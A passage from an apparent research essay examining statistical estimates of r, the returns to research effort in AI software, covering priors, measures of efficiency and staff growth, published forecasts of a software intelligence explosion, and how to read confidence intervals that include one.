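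For computer vision, a single growth rate narrows the 90% range so that its upper end is three times its lower end, instead of about 1,400 times. This precision is possible only because the analyst assumes that the Jones law and its description of randomness are correct. The analyst cannot test either assumption with one data point, so the interval could be far too narrow if the model is wrong.

#### What changes with the priors

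The prior for θ matters because it sets how fast the analyst expects A to grow at the start. Erdil and colleagues chose it so that growth typically starts at the steady rate, r times the growth rate of effort. If progress is much slower than expected, low values of r become more probable, because steeply diminishing returns would explain the shortfall. An analyst who had expected faster progress would therefore get a lower estimate of r from the same data. Erdil and colleagues call this choice "quite significant" but do not quantify its effect.

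This choice of prior also helps explain why the posterior medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are so close to the simple ratios. The prior makes steady growth the typical case, the ratio equals r when growth is steady, and a single average growth rate can't show whether it was. In chess, where there was enough data to check, the ratio was nearly three times too high. Correcting an error of that size would lower the estimate for computer vision to about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect the same error there, and for US productivity the ratio was almost right, but the four intervals make little allowance for such an error.

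A prior that reflects existing beliefs about AI progress does not solve the problem either. Erdil and colleagues warn that if those beliefs come from the same record of progress, the analyst counts the evidence twice.

#### Which intervals exclude one

Among the survey's four 90% intervals, only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. Epoch AI nevertheless writes in its summary of the survey that none of the four results is statistically significant. Both statements can be true if the summary uses a stricter standard, such as a 95% interval. The lower end of that interval, the 2.5th percentile, could be below 1, but the survey does not report it.

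The SAT result depends on weak data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and the abstract of a 2020 paper, which says that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. Progress also varied a lot between types of SAT problem. If the true doubling time were three years and the interval for r shrank in proportion, its lower end would be about 0.85. However, "at least as much" is also consistent with faster progress, which would raise r.

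The count of authors is another source of error. A paper counted toward computer vision only if it was labelled as both computer vision and deep learning. Deep learning was a young field in 2012, so the number of authors started low and grew quickly. A broader count would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r. For example, if the number of authors had doubled every 26 months instead of every 13, the ratio would be 2.9. Chan and colleagues note that this type of mistake can bias r in either direction. Leaving out a neighbouring field biases the estimate unless that field's workforce grew at the same rate.

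### Ratios with a small denominator

Because r is λ divided by β, its interval becomes lopsided when β might be close to zero. Suppose λ is known to be 1 and the estimate of β is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. Going two standard errors either way gives a range for β from 0.1 to 0.9. The estimate of r is then 2 and its range is 1.1 to 10, which extends 0.9 below the estimate and 8 above it. A symmetric interval around 2 would extend too far below the estimate and not nearly far enough above it.

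If the standard error of β is 0.3 instead, the range for β includes zero and r has no upper limit. A slightly negative β means that each discovery makes the next one a little easier, which favours acceleration even more than a small positive β does. But dividing by a negative β close to zero produces a large negative r, which looks like extremely poor returns, so it makes no sense to average such values with the others.

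The US productivity estimate has this problem because its β is only about two standard errors from zero. The ratio of two normally distributed quantities has no finite standard deviation, so the standard error of 17.4 that Erdil and colleagues got from all the resampled fits would not converge with more resampling.

The chess estimate is much more stable because its β is about seven standard errors from zero, but its error is probably still somewhat skewed. With λ held at 0.392, lowering β by two standard errors raises r by 0.32, while raising β by the same amount lowers r by only 0.18. The range of 0.53 to 1.12, which *Efficiency vs Capability* also uses, doesn't reflect this skew because it is based on a normal distribution for the error in r.

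Percentiles avoid the problem as long as β is positive, and Erdil and colleagues report them for their four Bayesian cases. One can also estimate the difference λ − β, whose sign determines whether progress speeds up in the simplest model. This estimate remains stable even if β is close to zero. For Stockfish, the difference is −0.08. The published standard errors imply that the errors in λ and β are positively correlated, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.07.

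### Whether effort caused the progress

All four methods can produce a value of r even if research effort did not contribute to the progress. The simple ratio is the most vulnerable to this problem. If the number of pizzerias in the United States had also grown by 5.15% a year since 1948, dividing productivity growth by pizzeria growth would give the same 0.27, though nobody would conclude that pizzerias drive productivity.

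A full record at least makes it possible to test whether effort helps to explain progress. Erdil and colleagues regard this test as the minimum that any measure of effort should pass, but report that many fail it in practice, as the US measure did. A measure can fail even if research matters, because effort and productivity may have risen too smoothly to separate the effect of researchers from a trend that would have occurred anyway. The measure itself can also be flawed, as when effort is measured by patents and a change in patent law doubles filings without any change in research. Progress will then seem not to respond to effort, and the estimate of λ will be too low.

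Passing the test doesn't rule out a biased estimate of λ either, because progress, or the prospect of it, can affect how many tests developers run. Stockfish developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, for instance after the switch to neural networks. Testing and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests contributed little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. If developers instead test more when progress has stalled, the estimate would be too low.

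Economists usually address this with an instrument, something that changes effort but has no other connection to progress. For example, a sponsor might lend the project a thousand computers for a year for reasons unrelated to the state of chess programming. Any change in the speed of progress that followed could then be attributed to the additional tests. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish but found no convincing one, so their estimate of 0.83 rests on the assumption that the rate of progress did not affect the number of tests.

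Another factor may also have driven both effort and progress, or grown alongside effort and caused some of the progress attributed to it. In AI, the obvious candidate is computing power. The number of researchers and the size of their computers have both grown quickly, and Chan and colleagues point out that some gains credited to better software may have depended on the larger computers. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, improves efficiency a great deal in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If researchers had made the same discoveries while their computers stayed the same size, A would have risen less. An r estimated from this period is therefore likely to be too high for a future in which AI systems do research on a fixed stock of computers.

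## Estimates of r for AI software

Nearly every estimate of r for AI software is essentially the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. There are several ways to measure each rate, and the choice between them can move r from below one to above ten, a wider range than any published interval covers.

Growth rates are easiest to compare in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 0.69 log points a year, and one that triples grows by 1.10. r is a ratio of doublings, so it is also a ratio of log points.

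### Measures of software progress

Researchers usually measure A by fixing a level of performance, such as a test score, and tracking how much computing it takes to reach that level as methods improve. When the computing needed halves, A has doubled. The table gives four measures of this kind.

| What becomes cheaper | Period | Speed | Interval | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training an image-recognition system | 2012–2022 | halves every 9 months | 4 to 25 months (95%) | 0.92 |
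| Pretraining a language model | 2012–2023 | halves every 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 0.99 |
| Running a language model | April 2024–November 2025 | falls 3.2-fold a year | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | 1.17 |
| All training of a language model | recent years | falls about 10-fold a year | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.30 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the first three figures. Epoch AI researchers produced the two training figures, using 231 models for the language one. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

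The figure for running costs comes from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025). They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Because prices also depend on profit margins and chip costs, they used only open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition limits the margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year. The result depends strongly on the score chosen. Without these corrections, the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI's September 2026 figure, a 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI, also describes prices, which can fall for reasons other than better software.

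*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time for language models: about 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months implied by a 2025 remark from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the price study. The estimates are close, but Amodei offered his as a guess, and Epoch AI's measures the cost of training while the price study's measures the cost of running a model.

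The 10-fold figure is also a guess, though Anson Ho explains it carefully in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The published pretraining estimates he reviews have error bars that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and none fully captures the later phases of training, which now include teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Ho therefore puts progress across all training at about 10-fold a year, and warns that his guess might be different on another day.

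The error bars are wide because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used, and because models soon reach the top score on any given test, so few tests cover a long period. One method draws a line through the cheapest models that reached a given score. Each line has only a handful of models, and the method has produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Another method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, but its results depend on the model's assumptions. Ho says that one of his papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. His colleague Parker Whitfill says that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

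A direct comparison of two OpenAI models implies more moderate progress, 2- to 5-fold a year. Training gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing as training the much older GPT-3, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. The relationship between computing and scores among OpenAI's earlier models indicates how much more computing the old methods would have needed to match it.

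### Which measure fits the feedback loop

The feedback loop requires better software to produce more AI labour from the same computers. Making models cheaper to run does this directly. *Efficiency vs Capability* also counts better work at the same cost as such a gain, assuming that quality and cost are interchangeable within a single task. Of the four measures in the table, the price of running a model is therefore the closest match to what the loop requires.

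Reducing the computing needed to train AI systems adds AI labour only indirectly, but most estimates of r use training efficiency because the records are longer. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect training efficiency and running efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates. They cite OpenAI's measurements for image recognition, where the computing needed to run a system halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and the computing needed to train one halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. These rates are close, but they cover only one field and date from well before today's language models.

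The price measure covers only a small set of open-weight models over about a year and a half, and it may count extra spending on training as better software. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one, so that it performs like a model that costs more to run. A tenfold cut in running costs takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing in training. Dividing by hardware prices doesn't remove this effect. If part of the 3.2-fold yearly fall came from larger training runs, that part would stop once the stock of computers was fixed, and an r based on the full fall would be too high.

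### Measures of research effort

Headcount is the most common measure of research effort, but its growth rate depends heavily on who is counted. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 0.85 log points a year (2.3-fold) since late 2022, and Epoch AI's data on several leading laboratories give about 0.88. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses 0.86. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff grow by only about 0.21 log points a year (23%).

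Counting only laboratory staff leaves out research done elsewhere that companies build on, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to research on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But a count of the whole sector includes many people whose work has no bearing on the best models, and Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the large companies may fail at the scale of those companies' training runs.

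Headcounts also include people who do no research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that total staff at leading laboratories grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, but warns that the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. If a laboratory's sales staff has grown faster than its research staff, its headcount overstates the growth in research effort and makes r look too low.

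Computers are a research input too, since researchers use them to test ideas. To combine them with staff, Ho and Whitfill weight each input's growth by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company will move money between salaries and computers until an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress either way. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which total effort rises when that input grows by 1%. They put the share for computers at about two thirds and the growth in computing at 1.3 log points a year, which gives

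growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 log points a year

The shares are guesses, but they have little effect on the total here because the two inputs grow at similar rates. Raising the share for computers from 0.59 to 0.75, the range Ho and Whitfill consider, increases the total only from 1.12 to 1.19.

AI systems now do some of the research, and none of these measures includes their work. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this computing out of their calculation because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of total research spending it represents. An estimate for 2026 that counted only human staff could attribute to them progress that AI systems had helped to produce, which would make r too high.

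### How much the choice changes r

In computer vision, the estimate of r depends heavily on which staff are counted. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year. Dividing this by the growth rate of laboratory staff (0.86) gives an r of 1.07, while dividing it by the growth rate of staff across the sector (0.21) gives 4.4. The table repeats the calculation for all four measures of progress.

| Measure of progress | Laboratory staff and computing (1.15) | Laboratory staff (0.86) | Staff across the sector (0.21) |
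|---|---|---|---|
| Training, computer vision (0.92) | 0.80 | 1.07 | 4.4 |
| Pretraining, language models (0.99) | 0.86 | 1.15 | 4.8 |
| Running language models (1.17) | 1.02 | 1.36 | 5.6 |
| All training, language models (2.30) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 11 |

Statistical error adds to this uncertainty. The interval for the halving time in vision runs from 4 to 25 months, or from 2.08 down to 0.33 log points a year. With laboratory staff as the measure of effort, this gives a range for r from about 0.4 to 2.4, even if the staff figure is exactly right. The narrower interval for language gives a range from about 0.7 to 2.1.

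The periods don't match either. The vision record covers 2012 to 2022, but the growth rate for laboratory staff describes the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Effort cannot have grown that fast throughout the earlier decade, because at 0.86 log points a year, a thousand researchers in 2012 would have become more than five million by 2022. Erdil and colleagues compared vision's progress with the number of authors in the field over the same ten years. By that measure, effort grew by 0.64 log points a year, which gives a simple ratio of 1.45 instead of 1.07.

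The figures for running costs and laboratory staff are the best pair to combine, because both describe recent years and the feedback loop requires AI to become cheaper to run. Together they give an r of 1.36, with a range of 0.5 to 2.2 once the error in the price trend is included. The two measures are a reasonable choice, but the problems with prices and headcounts still make the estimate unreliable.

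Ho thinks that much of the progress his 10-fold figure describes comes from better training data. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data, including data from outside suppliers. Those suppliers contribute to the research effort, but laboratory headcounts don't include them. If spending on data has grown faster than staff, the 2.7 in the table is too high.

Some of the savings also depend on first training a larger model. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, and training it took about 3% as much computing. A measure that counts only the smaller model's training makes the software look more efficient than it is for a company that must pay to train both.

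### Published estimates

Published values of r reflect different choices among these measures, and some include adjustments based on judgement. The table includes the value that Davidson and Houlden used in Forethought's 2025 forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and the one in GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of how AI automation could affect the economy.

| Source | Date | Central value of r | Range | Meaning of the range | Basis |
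|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | March 2025 | none | 1 to 4 | best guess | growth rates from several fields, adjusted upward |
| Eth and Davidson, computers fixed | March 2025 | none | 0.5 to 2 | best guess | the same, reduced by judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | limits of an assumed distribution | computer vision, with adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill, language | 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 90% credible interval | training efficiency and number of papers |
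| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 90% credible interval | training efficiency and number of papers |
| GATE | 2025 | 1.25 | – | – | input to an economic model |
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | 1 | – | rough calibration | training efficiency, laboratory staff and computing |

The widths of the ranges are not comparable, because only the two credible intervals have a stated probability. The values also apply to different conditions. The 1.2 and the range from 0.5 to 2 already allow for a fixed stock of computers, whereas Ho and Whitfill's two estimates are for a period in which computing grew quickly. Correcting the 1.2 or the range from 0.5 to 2 for fixed computing would therefore make the same adjustment twice.

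#### Eth and Davidson's range

Eth and Davidson start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, giving the most weight to the one for computer vision, an r of 1.4. As an outside check, they consider algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm has become 28% more efficient per year on large problems. They measure research effort by the number of programmers in the United States and the number of computer science degrees, which both grew by roughly 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

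They advise treating that result with particular caution, and its reliance on the median is a good reason to. Nearly half of the types of algorithm barely improved, and the median type ranks only just above them. If a few more types had stagnated, the median rate of improvement would have been close to zero, and so would r. Another reason for caution is that few programmers do research on algorithms.

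Eth and Davidson argue that r should be higher than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, training methods are only one source of progress. Improvements after pretraining, and techniques that make a model produce text faster, multiply the gains and could raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, software also gives AI systems new abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, and this could plausibly double r again. Applying both factors in full would raise the estimate for vision from 1.4 to 5.6. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

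When measuring the level of software, A, a new ability can count as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as a doubling of efficiency would. Research effort then rises in proportion to A by definition, so the threshold stays at r = 1. The uncertainty is then in the value of r rather than in the threshold, because someone has to decide how many doublings to count for each new ability.

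Finally, they halve the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of computers stops growing. They would go toward the low end if progress depends on large experiments, and toward the high end if methods that need little compute, such as better prompts, can achieve a lot. The halving is based on judgement rather than measurement, and without it the whole range would be at or above one.

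#### Ho and Whitfill's two measures of effort

Ho and Whitfill use the same kind of Bayesian model as Erdil and colleagues, but measure effort by the number of papers. For language models, they count papers labelled as both natural language processing and deep learning. This gives a central estimate of 1.89 for r, the only one in the table whose interval lies entirely above one.

The same article also gives an alternative measure of effort, the weighted growth of staff and computing. Dividing software progress of 1.1 log points a year by this weighted growth of 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. The two approaches use nearly the same rate of progress for the same type of software, so most of the difference between 1.89 and 0.96 comes from the measure of effort.

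Both results assume that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. If Ho's later guess of tenfold is right and the effort figures stay the same, both would roughly double, to about 4 and 2. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold annual growth in both efficiency and effort, which gives exactly 1. They describe their calibration as very rough, and the data they list would support other values, such as 3.3 if progress is tenfold and staff doubles each year.

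### Davidson's adjustments

Tom Davidson has explained how he adjusts the vision estimate of 1.4 to reach the 1.2 in his forecast with Houlden. Each adjustment corrects for a difference between the vision record and AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of computers.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
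| Improvements after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing for experiments no longer grows | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish faster as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts a gain in training efficiency into an equivalent gain in running efficiency. Davidson cites small machine-learning experiments in which doubling training efficiency was equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of running efficiency, and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. He gives more weight to the experiments and chooses 2. For improvements after pretraining, he guesses a factor between 1 and 2.

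The factor of 0.75 is a mild reduction to account for computing power no longer growing. Davidson argues that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. Those runs have grown along with the supply of computing power, so researchers have never been able to run many more such experiments from one year to the next.

Davidson next cuts r by nearly half, on the idea that each generation of larger computers gives researchers a new set of easy discoveries. To measure the effect, Davidson compares Epoch AI's halving time of 9 months for vision with OpenAI's 16 months. OpenAI's figure is for a fixed level of performance, so it should exclude discoveries that only help at larger scales. But 16 months lies well inside Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 25 months, so the difference could be statistical noise. If it is, there is no reason to make the cut.

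For the last step, Davidson assumes that software can go through about ten more tenfold improvements before it reaches physical limits, and that r falls by the same amount with each one until it reaches zero. He subtracts 0.5 for the progress he expects by 2030.

The final value is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Small changes to any of these adjustments can move r across 1. If the first factor were 1.7, as in the experiments, and the other steps stayed the same, the result would be 0.96. A first factor of 2.5 would give about 1.6. Leaving out the factor of 9/16 would give about 2.5.

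Davidson allows for this with a range from a third of his central value to three times that value. He treats equal ratios as equally likely, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The width of the range seems reasonable. If each of the five adjustments could independently be off by 30% in either direction, together they could be off by a factor of about 1.8. Adding the statistical uncertainty of the vision estimate raises this to about 2.2, which still doesn't account for flaws in the underlying data.

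### Estimates that share data

Most of the central values in the table are at or a little above one, but they are not fully independent, because many of them depend on the same few measurements. Epoch AI's record of efficiency in computer vision underlies the 1.4 that Eth and Davidson emphasise, the starting point for Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, and Ho and Whitfill's 1.26. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's estimate for language models in their calibration, and *Efficiency vs Capability* includes both records in its pooled estimate of 1.07. That paper's figure for laboratory staff also comes partly from the same OpenAI headcount that Ho and Whitfill use.

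An error in a shared measurement affects every estimate built on it. If the true halving time for vision were 18 months instead of 9, which is well within the interval, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for vision and Davidson's starting point would both be about twice as high as they should be, even though they agree with each other.

The effect on precision is easy to calculate. If n estimates each have a standard error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho), then

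standard error of the average = s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose five estimates of r each have a standard error of 0.4. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.18. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard error of 0.37, hardly better than a single estimate. Adding more estimates with the same standard error and correlation could never reduce that below about 0.36.

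Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.26 for vision is close to the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues found, although one study measured effort by papers and the other by authors. This suggests that the choice of measure makes only a modest difference. Because the studies share data, their agreement is not evidence that the efficiency record is right or that the field's boundaries are correct.

Estimates from separate records would add more evidence. The estimate of r for the chess program Stockfish, 0.83, uses its own data on both progress and effort, though chess programs may not be a good guide to language models. Gundlach and colleagues' price data are also separate from the training records, so they can be used to partly check those records.

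Estimates from separate records can share an error if analysts treat the records in the same way. The estimates based on average growth rates all assume that progress was steady. If that assumption is as wrong for AI software as it was for chess, most of the central values in the table are too high.

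## What an interval that contains one does and does not show

Most published ranges for r include one. People sometimes take such a range to mean that r is probably about one, or that the data are useless, but neither follows. The chess program Stockfish is a good case to work through because its data are the best available. Its estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

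0.825 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.53 to 1.12

The value r = 1 lies inside this interval, at a distance of

z = (1 − 0.825) / 0.15 = 1.17 standard errors

If r were 1 and the model were correct, about 24% of estimates would be at least as far from 1, in either direction, as the chess estimate. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.24. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the chess estimate does not differ significantly from 1.

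Amrhein and Greenland (2022), in *Discuss practical importance of results based on interval estimates and p-value functions*, suggest comparing p-values with coin tosses. A p-value of 0.24 is about as surprising as two heads in a row from a fair coin, and few people would conclude from that that a coin is loaded. Even a p-value of 0.05 is only slightly more surprising than four heads in a row.

They also recommend computing p-values for several possible values, because testing only one draws attention to it and away from the others. The table gives these p-values for chess. Its last column shows the likelihood of each value of r (the probability of the observed data given that value) divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting value. With normal errors, this ratio is e^(−z²/2).

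| Possible value of r | Distance from the estimate, in standard errors | Two-sided p-value | Likelihood relative to the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 0.825 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1.4 | 3.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The chess data are about twice as probable if r is 0.825 as if r is 1. Since 0.825 is the best-fitting value, no other value has a larger advantage over 1. Epoch AI describes the chess result as weak evidence against accelerating progress, which is fair for a ratio of about 2 to 1.

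The chess data are much stronger evidence against high values of r, being more than a thousand times as probable if r is 0.825 as if it is 1.4. The exact ratio is unreliable because the normal distribution approximates the probability of such large errors poorly. Still, if AI research had the same returns as chess programming, rapid acceleration would be very unlikely. An interval that contains one can therefore still be informative about the outcomes that matter most.

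### Absence of evidence

Medical researchers have long misread non-significant results. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left them only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

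The chess estimate has a milder version of the same problem. If r for chess is really 0.825, progress would slow down in the simplest model, but a study with a standard error of 0.15 would exclude 1 from its 95% interval only about 21% of the time. An interval that contains 1 is therefore no reason to think that r is 1 or higher.

An interval that contains 1 is no reason to think that r equals 1 either. As the table shows, 0.65 fits the data exactly as well as 1, and every value between them fits better. More generally, Amrhein and Greenland write that a tested value inside an interval is only one of many that are reasonably compatible with the data. They would rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals" for this reason.

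One of their examples is much like the estimates of r that have a median above one. A study compared the rates of later autism diagnosis in children who were and were not exposed to antidepressants during pregnancy. The best estimate was a 61% higher rate among exposed children, with a 95% interval from almost exactly no difference to an increase of nearly 160%. The effect was not statistically significant, but most values in the interval fit the data better than no effect does.

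The opposite mistake is to treat a central estimate below one as a finding that r is below one. The chess data give a central estimate of 0.825, but they favour values below one only weakly, and quoting the estimate without its interval hides this. Erdil and colleagues report that the estimate is significantly greater than zero but not significantly less than one.

These errors are hard to eliminate. In a 2004 letter to the *BMJ*, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland criticised papers in a single issue of the journal. One paper concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections, although its confidence interval included an 18-percentage-point reduction in risk.

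In their August 1995 note, Altman and Bland also question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. One of their examples is the possible spread of BSE, or "mad cow disease", from cattle to people. In March 1996 the British government announced that the disease had probably infected people.

### The probability that r exceeds one

Someone planning for accelerating progress wants to know how likely it is that r is above one. The p-value of 24% is instead the probability of an estimate at least this far from one if r is one. Converting it into a probability that r is above one requires a prior.

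A flat prior, which treats all values of r as equally likely, is the easiest to work with. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred on 0.825 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and about 12% of it lies above one. Greenland and Poole (2013) show that, in general, half the two-sided p-value is the probability under a flat prior that the true value and the estimate lie on opposite sides of the tested value. The chess estimate has a p-value of 0.24 for r = 1, which gives the same 12%, and one of their worked examples has the same two figures.

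They also show that half the p-value is a lower bound for any prior that is symmetric around the tested value and has a single peak there. For chess, someone who begins undecided about whether r is above or below one, and thinks values near one are the most likely, should therefore end up with a probability of at least 12% that r is above one. A normal prior centred on one gives 15% if its standard deviation is 0.3 and 20% if it is 0.15.

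Nobody believes a flat prior, because it makes an r between 100 and 101 as likely as an r between zero and one. Greenland and Poole accept this objection, and suggest reading the result of using a flat prior as a summary of the data that leaves out what people already know.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) discusses a similar case, in which a p-value of 0.2 and a flat prior give a 90% probability that an effect is positive. He doesn't believe that figure and wouldn't offer odds of 9 to 1 based on it. The corresponding odds for chess are about 7 to 1 that r is below one. Anyone who would hesitate to offer those odds has other beliefs about r, which should be in the prior.

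Whether a prior is flat also depends on the scale. Greenland and Poole put the flat prior on the scale where errors are closest to normal, which for ratios is usually the logarithm. Putting it on the logarithm of r raises the probability for chess from 12% to 14.5%, so analysts who choose different scales will get slightly different probabilities from the same data.

#### How much the prior matters

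The next table compares the chess estimate with a much weaker estimate of 1.07, the pooled value in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The standard error of 0.5 is an assumption for illustration. Each normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Prior for r | Probability that r > 1 before the data | After an estimate of 0.825 ± 0.15 | After an estimate of 1.07 ± 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
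| Flat | undefined | 12% | 56% |
| Normal, centred on 0.5 | 16% | 8% | 27% |
| Normal, centred on 1 | 50% | 13% | 54% |
| Normal, centred on 1.5 | 84% | 20% | 79% |

An economist might choose the prior centred on 0.5, since the estimates for the whole US economy are 0.25 and 0.32. Someone who thinks that software resembles computer chips, for which r is about 5, would start higher. (Normal priors give some weight to negative values of r, which make little sense, but this hardly affects the results.)

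For chess, the three people with normal priors begin with probabilities between 16% and 84% that r is above one, and end between 8% and 20%. They still disagree, but all of them now think r is probably below one. With the weak estimate they end between 27% and 79%, because it is too imprecise to outweigh their priors. The sceptic's prior, for example, has the same standard deviation as the estimate, so the two get equal weight and her posterior is centred halfway between 0.5 and 1.07, at 0.785. Its standard deviation is 0.5/√2 = 0.35, so r = 1 is about 0.6 standard deviations above the centre, and she is left with a 27% probability that r is above one.

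A claim that r "probably" exceeds one depends mostly on the prior when it rests on an estimate like this. The 56% probability under a flat prior reflects only that the estimate of 1.07 is slightly above one, and is not a neutral reading of the data.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether automating AI research will make progress accelerate or plateau. It adds that new data may not settle the question, because the competing views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, a person who thinks progress comes mainly from large experiments can accept a high estimate of r and still expect r to fall once computing power stops growing.

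#### Below one or exactly one

The statistician Stephen Senn points out in *Double Jeopardy?* (2015) that testing an exact value and testing a one-sided claim give the same p-value, but the Bayesian answers are very different. For r, the two hypotheses are "r is exactly one" and "r is at most one".

Suppose an analyst gives half of her prior probability to r being exactly one and spreads the other half over a normal distribution with a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.5. Although the chess estimate is 0.825, it raises her probability that r is exactly one from 50% to about 65%, because the normal distribution includes many values, such as 0.3 and 1.8, that fit the chess data far worse than one does. Her probability that r is above one falls to less than 5%, compared with 13% if she had spread all of her prior probability over the normal distribution.

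A prior with a spike of probability at exactly r = 1 would be strange. Greenland and Poole object that such a spike amounts to a bet that decisive evidence for the exact value already exists, and they would want something like a well-supported physical law to justify it. The value of r depends on how difficult research is, and no such law or theory predicts that it should be exactly one, the threshold between slowing down and speeding up. It makes more sense to ask how much probability lies on each side of one.

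### Several estimates above one

Erdil and colleagues analysed four kinds of software with Bayesian methods, starting each time from a prior probability of 50% that r exceeds one. The median estimate of r was above one for all four, but the posterior probability that r exceeds one varied. For computer vision it is between 75% and 95%, because the 5th percentile of r is 0.82 and the 25th is 1.24. It is in the same range for reinforcement learning, whose 25th percentile is 1.10. For SAT solvers it is above 95%, and for linear programming, with a median of 1.08, it is only slightly above 50%.

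Results that are individually weak can add up to strong evidence. Altman and Bland give the example of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed a clear 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value because they looked at the trials one by one.

The trials could be pooled because each had its own patients, so chance results in one did not affect the others. Suppose that 24 studies each produce an estimate of r that is one standard error above 1. If their errors are independent, the average is 4.9 standard errors above 1, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a million times. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average is only 1.4 standard errors above 1 (p = 0.17).

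If r were one everywhere and each of the four medians were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that all four exceed one would be 1 in 16 with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the chance would be 1 in 5, so finding all four above one would hardly be surprising.

The four estimates are probably correlated, because they share a prior, a model of randomness and a way of measuring effort by counting authors. They also rest on the expectation that growth was roughly steady, which was badly wrong for chess. Applying the correction needed for chess to all four medians would lower computer vision to 0.49, reinforcement learning to 0.54 and linear programming to 0.37, leaving only SAT solvers, at 1.2, above one. Nobody knows whether that correction applies, but a single shared mistake could move three of the four medians below the threshold.

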